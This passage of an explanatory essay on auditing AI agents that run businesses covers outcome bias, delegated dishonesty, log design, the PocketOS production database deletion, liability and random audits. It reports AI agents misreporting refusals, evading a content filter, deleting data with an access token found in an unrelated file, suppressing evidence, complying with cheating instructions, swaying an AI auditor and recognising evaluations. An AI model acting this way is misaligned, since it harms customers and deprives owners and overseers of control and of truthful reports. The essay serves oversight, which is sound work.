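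An automatic alarm requires someone to choose a threshold, which is no easier than deciding case by case when to step in. According to Dekker and Woods, designers typically set such alarms to go off either too early or too late. They also distinguish between anomalies and exceptions, which alarms tend to mix up. An anomaly is a departure from the expected course of events, while an exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge isn't handling events well. A wet month that cuts sales is an anomaly, but the agent may be handling it perfectly. If an agent achieves record sales by lying to customers, there is an exception even though the owner sees no anomaly they would want to investigate.

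### Supervisors who get out of practice

Stepping in is harder for someone who has not been following the work. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the controls were doing. The supervisors often let problems grow because they were unsure how their actions would interfere with the automatic corrections.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do alone, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same applies to AI agents. People who supervise agents have to follow a long and rapid stream of plans, actions and messages while doing their own work. They tire of approving requests and start taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat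 an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a slower loss of skill. People who hand over a task get less practice at looking for evidence and doubting plausible answers, and checking the agent requires both. Newcomers may never acquire these skills. The researchers suspect the problem can reinforce itself, because developers train AI systems partly on human feedback, and tired or unskilled supervisors give worse feedback.

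This is a position paper that draws together other people's research, and much of the direct evidence on agents comes from programming. It is a warning about a likely problem more than a measurement of its size. It is not an argument for constant approval either, since approval fatigue is one of the harms it describes.

An owner who checks the records only after losses avoids that fatigue but gets very little practice. With the trigger from the earlier example, the owner of an honest agent checks them about once every ten months. Those records always come from bad months, so a strange message to a supplier may seem to explain the loss even if the agent has sent similar messages every week for a year.

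### Judging a decision by its result

Owners who open the records after a loss already know the outcome. This can expose them to outcome bias, the tendency to let a known outcome change one's opinion of a decision even when it is no evidence of whether the decision was sensible at the time.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a man of 55 had stopped working because of heart pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Each student read a version in which the operation succeeded and a version in which the man died, with other cases in between. They were told to judge the quality of the thinking, and they rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

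The students gave the physician's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same. Across all seven matched pairs, success raised ratings by 0.70 points, or about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences between students, which is a large effect by the usual conventions. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design may have understated the bias.

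*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a much larger, preregistered replication that avoided that difficulty. The 692 participants, recruited online, no longer rated both versions of a case, and the outcome still affected their ratings.

In other experiments, Baron and Hershey found that people rated the thinking behind a gamble more highly when the option the gambler had rejected turned out badly. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should count said no, but then let outcomes affect their ratings. An owner who knows about the bias may therefore still be influenced by it.

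Baron and Hershey don't rule out outcomes as evidence. If the decision-maker knew something that the judge doesn't, a bad result may be a sign that the decision-maker ignored a warning. That is a fair reason for the owner to read the agent's records after a bad month, but it mostly stops applying once the owner has read them. Suppose the agent ordered 500 umbrellas because the forecast gave a 70% chance of a wet month, and the month was dry. If the log contains the forecast, the owner learns almost nothing more about the quality of the decision from the unsold umbrellas.

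The bias also works in the agent's favour. Lewis and Simmons (2020) note that people judge unwise decisions positively when they turn out well, and that researchers have found the same tendency in ethical judgements. An owner who happened to read a message refusing a refund might well consider it firm management during a record month, but might blame the same message for losing customers after a poor one.

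Lewis and Simmons found in experiments that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. This could make owners reluctant to adopt better checks. If misconduct raises a month's profit by £2,000, auditing one month in ten at random raises the chance of catching it from about 1% to 10%. If the finding carries over to audits, an owner would be keener on a measure that raised the chance from 80% to 89%, although both gains are about nine percentage points.

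### Risky methods that have worked so far

Some bad practices usually turn out well. Suppose an agent saves a shop money by buying phone chargers without asking for safety certificates, and in any month there is a 2% chance that one causes a fire. The shop has a 62% chance of going two years without a fire. During that time the chargers are cheap, profits are good and the supplier looks like the right choice.

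A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the owner initially thinks the chargers are equally likely to be dangerous, with a 2% monthly chance of fire, or safe, with a 0.1% chance. The probability of a year without a fire is 78% if they are dangerous and 99% if they are safe. By Bayes' rule, a year without a fire lowers the chance that they are dangerous only from 50% to 44%. Someone with outcome bias would probably feel much more reassured than this small change justifies.

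A near-miss should give more information than an uneventful month. If a charger melts on a customer's kitchen table and the fire goes out by itself, the owner has learned something important about the chargers for the price of one refund. But there was no disaster and the month's profit has hardly changed, so the near-miss counts as a success when judged by its result.

Dekker and Woods suggest that close calls can teach a supervisor who notices them, but that the lesson may not last. In their account, after a late intervention barely works, controllers start stepping in early. Early intervention removes the evidence of whether a real problem was developing, so it begins to look unnecessary, and the controllers drift back to waiting until the next scare. Dekker and Woods based this on consultations with practitioners and did not measure the cycle. A shop owner who reads only the profit figure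 doesn't see close calls and so can't learn from them.

### Whether owners want to know

The discussion so far assumes that the owner wants to find misconduct, but an owner who profits from it has a reason not to look. If an agent brings in £2,000 a month by refusing refunds that customers are legally owed, an owner who finds out must either stop the refusals and lose the money or knowingly let them continue. An owner who doesn't look can keep the money and a clear conscience, however a court later judges it. This is wilful ignorance, but to an outsider it looks the same as skipping checks to save time.

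The best evidence on how people use AI to distance themselves from their own dishonesty comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports the 13 experiments mentioned earlier. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. Reporting honestly paid 35 cents in total, while reporting a six every time paid 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

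| How the person reported or delegated | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. In a second, with 801, people could choose whether to delegate, and the half who did behaved much like those in the first. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of giving a dishonest order. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the details to the machine, so they don't have to write a plain lie such as "if 2, report 6".

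Carelessness could explain part of the 15% figure. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accurate end counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would count as honest 14% of the time. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because people were nearly always accurate when they reported the rolls themselves.

More importantly, the only way to raise profit in this game was to lie. In a shop, "maximise profit" can also mean finding a cheaper supplier or ordering fewer umbrellas, so the result doesn't imply that 85% of owners who write those words want their agents to cheat. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as owners of AI agents do. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people. That quarter is probably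 a better guide to how owners behave than the 85%, although the stakes were only a few cents.

The main difference between the language models and the human agents was how they responded to instructions to cheat fully. About half the human agents refused and reported honestly, even though they were paid to comply. Three of the four models tested complied 98% of the time, and the fourth 79%. In a similar experiment on tax, compliance was lower but still the most common response. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best against cheating, but an owner who would rather not know about the cheating has little reason to add one.

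A human employee who refuses a dishonest order makes it hard for the owner to stay unaware of it. If an AI agent quietly complies with such an order, an owner who reviews its work only after bad results doesn't have to read about it until profits fall.

Köbis and colleagues measured what people asked for, not whether they avoided checking afterwards, so the evidence that owners deliberately look away is indirect. In one supplementary study, people saw each agent's past reports of die rolls before choosing among them. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Owners with the same preference who checked the records in a good month would mostly see confirmation that they had the kind of agent they wanted.

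## What an investigation after a loss can establish

An owner who sincerely wants to know why profit fell still depends on what the agent's software recorded beforehand. Suppose the shop earns £5,000 in a month, below the £7,440 trigger for an audit, and the owner starts one. The owner has to preserve the records, work out what the agent did, compare it with the rules in force at the time, decide who was responsible and correct the fault.

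*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. The table applies them to the shop.

| Step | Condition | Example of a gap | What the owner then can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | Evidence integrity | The agent can edit its own log | Whether the log still matches what happened |
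| Rebuild the actions | Action recoverability | The log notes an email to a supplier but not its text | What price the agent quoted |
| Rebuild the circumstances | Lifecycle coverage | The log leaves out blocked attempts and retries | Whether the agent worked around a block |
| Compare with the rules | Policy checkability | The log has no field for approvals | Whether anyone approved a refund |
| Assign responsibility | Responsibility attribution | The log names the pricing program but not the agent that called it | Who or what started the price change |

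### Missing fields and altered logs

The owner should first copy the logs, that month's instructions to the agent, the model version and a list of what the agent was allowed to do. An auditor who has only the latest instructions may blame the agent for breaking a rule that did not exist when it acted.

Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering on four levels. At the lowest level, someone can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, an append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, a hash-chained log also gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entries before it, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. At the highest level, digital signatures let an outsider check the log without trusting the system that produced it. This protection matters more when the agent itself can delete records. In the simulation described in *I must delete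 the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), many agents suppressed evidence when told to protect their company. But even a signed log doesn't help if an event was recorded falsely or not recorded at all.

A missing field can limit an investigation more than a missing entry. Suppose the owner must approve every refund, and the log records the time, amount and customer for each one but has no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on a rule: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or the question is undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the verdict is undecidable, however long the log is. The owner could log another 3,000 refunds in the same format and still be unable to tell whether anyone had approved any of them. Adding an approval field would settle the question only for future refunds.

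The circumstances of an action can matter as much as the action. In one example, an agent looks up customer records and writes an email. A filter blocks the email, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the second version, which the agent sends. If the log shows only the lookup and the sent email, the sequence seems orderly, but an auditor can't tell whether the agent was correcting a mistake or evading a rule.

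Fuller records need little computing time. In tests reported by Nian and colleagues, Aegis, a program that checks each action before it runs and signs a record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. That is about 42 seconds a month for an agent that takes 5,000 actions a month. But Aegis could only partly trace who started an action, because it recorded which program carried out the action and not the whole chain of requests behind it.

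An owner without such records can establish only a little after a loss. One method hides a statistical pattern in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. When researchers removed the agents' names, its attributions were correct 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method has to be installed before anything goes wrong, and it can't show whether an agent followed a rule.

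### Reading the records

Somebody also has to read the log. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) of the research institute Data & Society describe a test in which a team of five agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If a shop's agent left a log that long for each of 100 tasks a month, the owner would have 50 hours of reading every month.

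Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

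A shop owner who checks only the profit would have approved that agent's work. But the scientists had an advantage, because they knew the correct method and reviewing agents was part of their research. An owner who uses an agent because they know little about pricing may not recognise a bad step even after reading all of them.

Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. What an agent writes while it works can also mislead. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) had agents work in a simulated company, where they were required to wait for a committee's approval before making an irreversible change. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change while declaring that it had refused. Khurdi found this by comparing the company's database before and after each run. Other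 models that did damage on this task mostly did so openly, so the false refusals may be largely specific to the Llama family. Still, an owner should check the agent's messages against bank statements, orders and stock, which show what changed.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about 30 hours later. He explains that the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one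 command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, which completed the deletion in nine seconds.

The database was gone, its backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental businesses to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Some of the damage was obvious at once, without a monthly profit figure, so this is about as favourable as a case for auditing after a bad result can be.

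Crane's team had to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails while also working out the cause. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. He says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens were available but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than its purpose required.

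Crane was also mistaken about the backups, though understandably, because Railway's own documentation said that wiping a volume deleted them. Abdelwahab explains that the command made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps copies elsewhere in case of disasters. An investigation that ended on Saturday evening would have recorded a permanent loss of three months of data, but Railway had recovered the data by Sunday.

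How long the recovery took depends on when one starts counting. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch. But Crane had written that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted a reply. The 30 minutes must therefore be counted from a later conversation, and PocketOS's customers waited more than a day.

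Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and presented its answer as a written confession. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given. The system rule it quoted forbids destructive "git" commands, which alter the stored history of a program's code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so an auditor who applied the rule word for word might find no violation, even though the deletion defeats the rule's purpose. The agent may have made that guess about the test environment, but it said so only after the deletion. The command and the token's permissions are better evidence because other people can check them.

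Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours and lets customers reverse them. Its dashboard already did this, but the route the agent used did not. This safeguard works even if the agent disobeys its instructions. Brinsa (2026) observes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. No correction could undo the disruption to the rental businesses that Saturday morning or recover the hours they spent rebuilding bookings by hand.

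Both main accounts come from interested parties. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his, and Abdelwahab's also advertises Railway's products for AI agents. They agree on the sequence of events, so that sequence is fairly reliable, but neither is an independent investigation. The powerful token was in that file before the agent found it, when PocketOS had no loss to prompt an investigation.

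### Misconduct outside the inquiry

People who investigate a loss usually stop once they find its cause. Suppose the shop's owner searches the agent's payments and finds £3,000 in careless refunds, which explains most of the bad month. The agent also refused refunds that customers were legally owed, but those refusals don't appear among the payments and they raised the month's profit, so the owner has no reason to look for them.

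Khurdi's experiment shows that a narrow check can miss damage even when it examines the right task. The simulation's automatic checker looked at whether the agent had reopened an incident and whether the change awaiting approval was still at the correct stage. Three of the models did damage in a total of 20 runs of this task. In 18 of those runs, they left the stage alone but altered something else without permission, such as the description or the implementation plan, and the checker passed all 18. Across all seven models whose results Khurdi reports for this task, the checker passed 19 of 39 damaging runs.

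An owner might do better than this, because a person can follow up something odd, which a fixed checker can't. But the earlier calculations assumed that every audit finds all the misconduct in the month's records, which now looks optimistic. In those calculations, an agent that gains the shop £2,000 a month by refusing refunds had about a 13% chance of facing at least one audit in a year. If the owner notices the refusals in only one in five audits prompted by a loss, the chance of discovering them that year falls to less than 3%.

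### Replaying the task

An owner who suspects a fault may give the agent the same task again and watch what it does. This is less reliable than retesting a broken till, because AI agents usually choose their words and actions partly at random and can behave differently with identical instructions.

Khurdi tested nine models on 20 customer service and computer support tasks, for a total of 2,128 runs, and restored the database to the same state before each run. Khurdi counted a run as damaging if the agent made an irreversible change outside its task, which included going ahead without a required approval. No model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 runs out of 16.

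Across the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the main sample, a single run would have looked clean 80% of the time on average. The figure was 57.5% in a separate sample of models that Khurdi hadn't used to develop the tasks. This second figure is weak confirmation because it comes from only five combinations, below Khurdi's minimum of eight.

Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. If each run has a 5 in 32 chance of damage, the chance that *n* runs all look clean is (1 − 5/32)ⁿ:

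| Number of replays | Chance that all look clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 18 | 5% |

The same arithmetic applies when an owner tests a correction. Suppose the owner rewrites the agent's instructions and thinks the change is equally likely to have removed the fault entirely or done nothing. One clean run raises the probability that the correction worked from 50% to only 54%. After 18 clean runs, it is about 96%. The owner also needs to run these tests on a copy of the shop's data, because testing in the real shop could repeat the fault there.

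Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage some of the time, so the results don't show how often agents do damage in ordinary businesses. The results also don't rule out faults that appear every time. None of the five damaging combinations in the separate sample had such a fault, but as many as 45% of damaging combinations still could. A replay that reproduces the fault is therefore useful evidence, but a single replay that doesn't is almost worthless.

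### Blaming the agent

A customer or regulator may later find what the owner's investigation missed, and the owner may then be tempted to say that the agent acted on its own. Cooper, for instance, described a "rogue customer AI" in a statement about PocketOS.

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, compared AI agents to tools. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes him as saying, "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

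The PocketOS case doesn't fit that description well, because nobody told the agent to delete anything. But people chose the agent, left the token where it could find it, and built a system that deleted data without asking for confirmation. Ferguson's argument is stronger when applied to the people who gave an agent its powers than when it assumes that the agent followed orders.

His remarks indicate how he intends to use the FTC's existing powers, but they are not law, and he said it was too early for new legislation. The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and American courts have long held that the FTC doesn't have to prove a company meant to deceive. A company can therefore break the law through misleading messages that nobody there has read, although what it knew can affect the penalty. It is less certain how the Act applies when an agent disobeys clear instructions.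 Zweifel-Keegan predicts that enforcement will in practice require companies to keep unalterable logs showing who authorised each task and what limits applied, though no FTC rule yet requires them.

Blaming an AI system may not protect a company from liability for the system's mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot that answers questions has less freedom than an agent that runs a shop. But the customer was in much the same position as a customer whose legally owed refund an agent refuses to pay, and the dispute was unrelated to the airline's financial results.

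AI developers' responsibility is less settled. In a 2024 dissent about Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, Ferguson argued that the maker of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the tool to break the law. The FTC has since opened an investigation covering OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, and plans to seek testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that any of them broke the law.

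Criminal law may leave a larger gap. The main American hacking statute applies to a person who accesses a computer intentionally, and the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents, and Congress is drafting bills. If a shop's agent broke into a supplier's computer to read its price list, it is unclear whether anyone would have committed a crime under the hacking statute.

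### Directors who did not look

Directors of a larger business owe the company some duty to monitor what it does. The best-known rules come from Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. In the *Caremark* decision of 1996, a Delaware court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that reports to them on whether the company is obeying the law. The state's Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006. Directors can be liable if they don't try to set up such a system, or if they consciously ignore what it reveals.

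*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Managers did report to the board on the company's operations, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream, and general business reports were no substitute for information about food safety.

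In the 2023 *McDonald's* case, the Court of Chancery held that senior officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. The claim was that the company's head of human resources had ignored warning signs of sexual harassment. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings, even if not perfectly. So directors don't breach the duty merely because something went badly wrong.

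These rules are settled, but how they apply to AI agents is still open to argument. A shareholder could compare a board that sees only an agent's profits with Blue Bell's board, especially if the agent handles nearly all the company's dealings with customers. The board could reply that it had chosen a cheap supervision system in good faith. It might well win, because shareholders have to show bad faith, and the *Caremark* court called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

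The board's position would be much weaker if it had seen many complaints about refused refunds and done nothing because profits were good. Delaware courts have held that directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even if they believe this will make it more money. A policy of auditing only when profits fall is no defence once directors know about the misconduct. But directors owe this duty to the company, so any damages normally go to the company and not to the customers who were refused refunds.

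### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places more specific duties on businesses that use AI, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, managing workers and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that sets ordinary shop prices and answers customers will usually fall outside this category, but it could fall within it if the owner also lets it choose staff.

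A business that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, and have people with the necessary training and authority oversee it. If the business has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents, which can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. These duties apply whether or not the business has lost money. For example, an agent that unlawfully rejected older job applicants could cause a serious incident even if it lowered the wage bill.

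The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

Businesses will also have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be long enough to investigate a sudden loss, but it is very short if the owner waits until misconduct becomes unprofitable. In the shop example, misconduct that adds £2,000 a month continues for an average of 88 months before a low profit triggers an audit. An owner who deleted each log after six months would by then have lost the records of the first 82 months.

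## Other rules for deciding when to look

The owner could shorten that 88-month wait to about four months without auditing honest months more often. The delay comes from waiting for low profits before auditing, and several other events could trigger an audit instead.

| Rule | What starts an audit | What the owner can still miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided trigger | Unusually low or unusually high profit | Misconduct that barely changes profit | Auditing honest agents that do well |
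| Random audit | A draw that ignores results | Misconduct in the months not drawn | Many audits that find nothing |
| Measure of a particular harm | For example, too many refused refunds | Harms the owner didn't think to measure | Collecting figures the agent can't distort |
| Periodic holdout test | A gap between work the agent did and similar work it didn't do | Effects too small for the size of the group | Taking some work away from the agent |
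| Outside complaint channel | A message from a customer, supplier or rival | Harm the victims never notice | Sorting out false complaints |

### Auditing very good months

Suppose the shop's owner adopts a two-sided trigger but still wants to audit 10% of honest months. Half of those audits now follow low profits and half follow high ones, so the two trigger levels are 1.645 standard deviations below and above the average profit in honest months, at about £6,710 and £13,290.

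When misconduct adds £2,000 to a month's profit, profit averages £12,000. The upper level is only 0.645 standard deviations above that average, so the owner audits about 26% of these months. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the owner also audits about 26% of the months in which misconduct lowers profit by £2,000. An owner who audits only after profits above £12,560 audits 39% of the months in which misconduct raises profit and 1.1% of those in which it lowers profit. These percentages are reversed under the low-profit trigger.

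| Rule | Misconduct costs £2,000 | Misconduct adds £2,000 | Misconduct adds £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low profit only | 39% | 1.1% | 9% |
| High profit only | 1.1% | 39% | 11% |
| Two-sided | 26% | 26% | 10% |
| Random, one month in ten | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The two-sided trigger is the best of these for an owner who doesn't know whether misconduct will lose or gain money. If half of the misconduct loses £2,000 and half gains £2,000, the owner finds 26 cases in 1,000 months, compared with 20 using the low-profit trigger. The low-profit trigger finds more only if over two thirds of the misconduct loses money. For a practice that continues every month, the average wait for an audit is 3.8 months, whether the practice loses or gains money. With the low-profit trigger, the average wait is 2.6 months for a loss and 88 months for a gain.

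Some of the extra audits fall on agents that are doing well. An honest agent that bargains well enough to average £12,000 would also be audited in 26% of months. At £200 each, these audits would cost about £53 a month, which is small next to the extra £2,000 the agent earns, provided the owner treats an audit as a check and not as an accusation. After several clean audits, the owner could raise both levels by £2,000 to suit this agent. But if those audits missed misconduct, the same misconduct would look normal from then on.

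The £100 effect in the last column of the table is a more serious problem. It is a twentieth of a standard deviation, about the same relative size as the unpaid refunds in the vending simulations. For an effect this small, a profit trigger does hardly better than choosing months at random, whichever level the owner sets. A random audit has the same 10% chance of reaching misconduct of any size, and a direct measure of the harm can do much better.

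### Roads in Indonesia and a lottery in Brazil

The evidence that audits change conduct, whatever the results look like, comes from studies of people. Olken (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with public money, typically around $8,800 each. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some of the villages and told them before construction that auditors would certainly come and would read the findings aloud at a village meeting.

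Engineers later dug samples from the roads and asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with the village's accounts. Some sand always blows off the truck, so the team built four short test roads to measure losses that didn't come from theft. Missing spending was 27.7% in villages with the usual small risk of an audit and 19.2% in villages that expected one. Villages that had already received a visit during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs, which suggests that most of the reduction came from the threat of an audit.

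Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as an expenditure ledger that broke the rules, and rarely anything that would support a prosecution. Misconduct can also move to wherever auditors don't look. The auditors didn't check family ties, and in audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, against an average of 30% for all households. Olken found some signs of favouritism, though relatives may just be reliable workers.

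An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by an estimated $468. The Indonesian government benefited from that reduction because it was paying for the roads and wanted the money spent on them. An audit that ends profitable misconduct is worth less to a shop owner, who pays for the audit and also loses the profit.

The villages in Olken's study knew they would be audited, whereas Brazil's federal government has used lotteries since 2003 to choose which municipalities to audit. Teams of 10 to 15 people spend a week or two in each one, checking how it spent several years of federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities on their first audit with others that the lottery had picked before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities audited before. In places with local media to report the audits, it also fell by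 7.5% for each additional neighbouring municipality that auditors had visited.

A 2009 experiment summarised by Avis and colleagues was closer to the shop's one month in ten. The audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. The announcement raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of local purchasing with waste or corruption by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits, reports published just before an election reduced corruption only briefly.

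The Brazilian results are less clear about what audits improve. Avis and colleagues found no reduction in mismanagement, as distinct from corruption. But *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, by Ferrali and Kim, found a short-run improvement among bureaucrats only in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. These results are a reason not to expect one audit to improve everything an agent does.

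The public draw is useful even in a small shop, because an owner working alone can easily skip a random audit. The owner could decide in advance to audit the past month whenever a published share index's first close of the new month ends in 7. That happens about one month in ten, and neither the owner nor the agent can influence it.

### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant normally chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half continued as before. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund.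 A technical agency also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

The old system produced almost no useful information. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution when the true share was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

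Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants reduced it most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat visits mattered most.

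An owner can prevent the agent from choosing or summarising the records the auditor reads. If the auditor is another AI system, the agent probably shouldn't be allowed to argue its case either. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an informal test in which an AI auditor changed its verdict to "compliant" in one in eight cases after the audited agent replied to its criticisms.

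### What may not carry over to AI agents

The people in these studies could face legal penalties or lose an election. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal penalties explains 72% of the fall in corruption in Brazil. In Indonesia, audits had the largest effect in villages whose heads faced re-election within two years. An AI agent faces neither risk, so it could easily respond less than people did, or not at all.

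*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) assumes that the principal cannot punish an AI system. The principal can still test it on simulated tasks while hiding whether each task is real. A shop owner could try this by sending the agent a refund request from an invented customer with a faulty kettle. The method depends on the agent not noticing the test. *Loss of oversight*, a post about a UK AI Security Institute report, describes models that recognise evaluations and change their behaviour as a growing threat to auditing. A random audit of past months avoids this problem because the agent was doing its ordinary work at the time.

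Random audits are useful even if they deter nothing, because they let the owner find and correct misconduct. If the chance of an audit is one in ten each month, an agent that refuses lawful refunds every month will continue for 10 months on average before an audit catches it. The owner can then change the agent's instructions or stop it from handling refunds.

Any random audit of an agent that can hide what it did needs durable records that the agent can't change. Gans and Holden (2026) address such agents in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the other party to a transaction supply part of the record. A supplier's system would issue a receipt for the agent's order or message, and the owner could compare it with the agent's own log. Invoices and bank statements already give a small shop some of this evidence.

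### Counting refused refunds

Suppose 40 customers a month ask the shop for refunds on faulty goods. An honest agent refuses about 10% of these requests, or four a month, for instance because the customer bought the goods somewhere else. The owner audits any month with seven or more refusals. If each request has the same chance of refusal, an honest agent will reach seven by chance in about 10% of months, so the owner audits no more than before.

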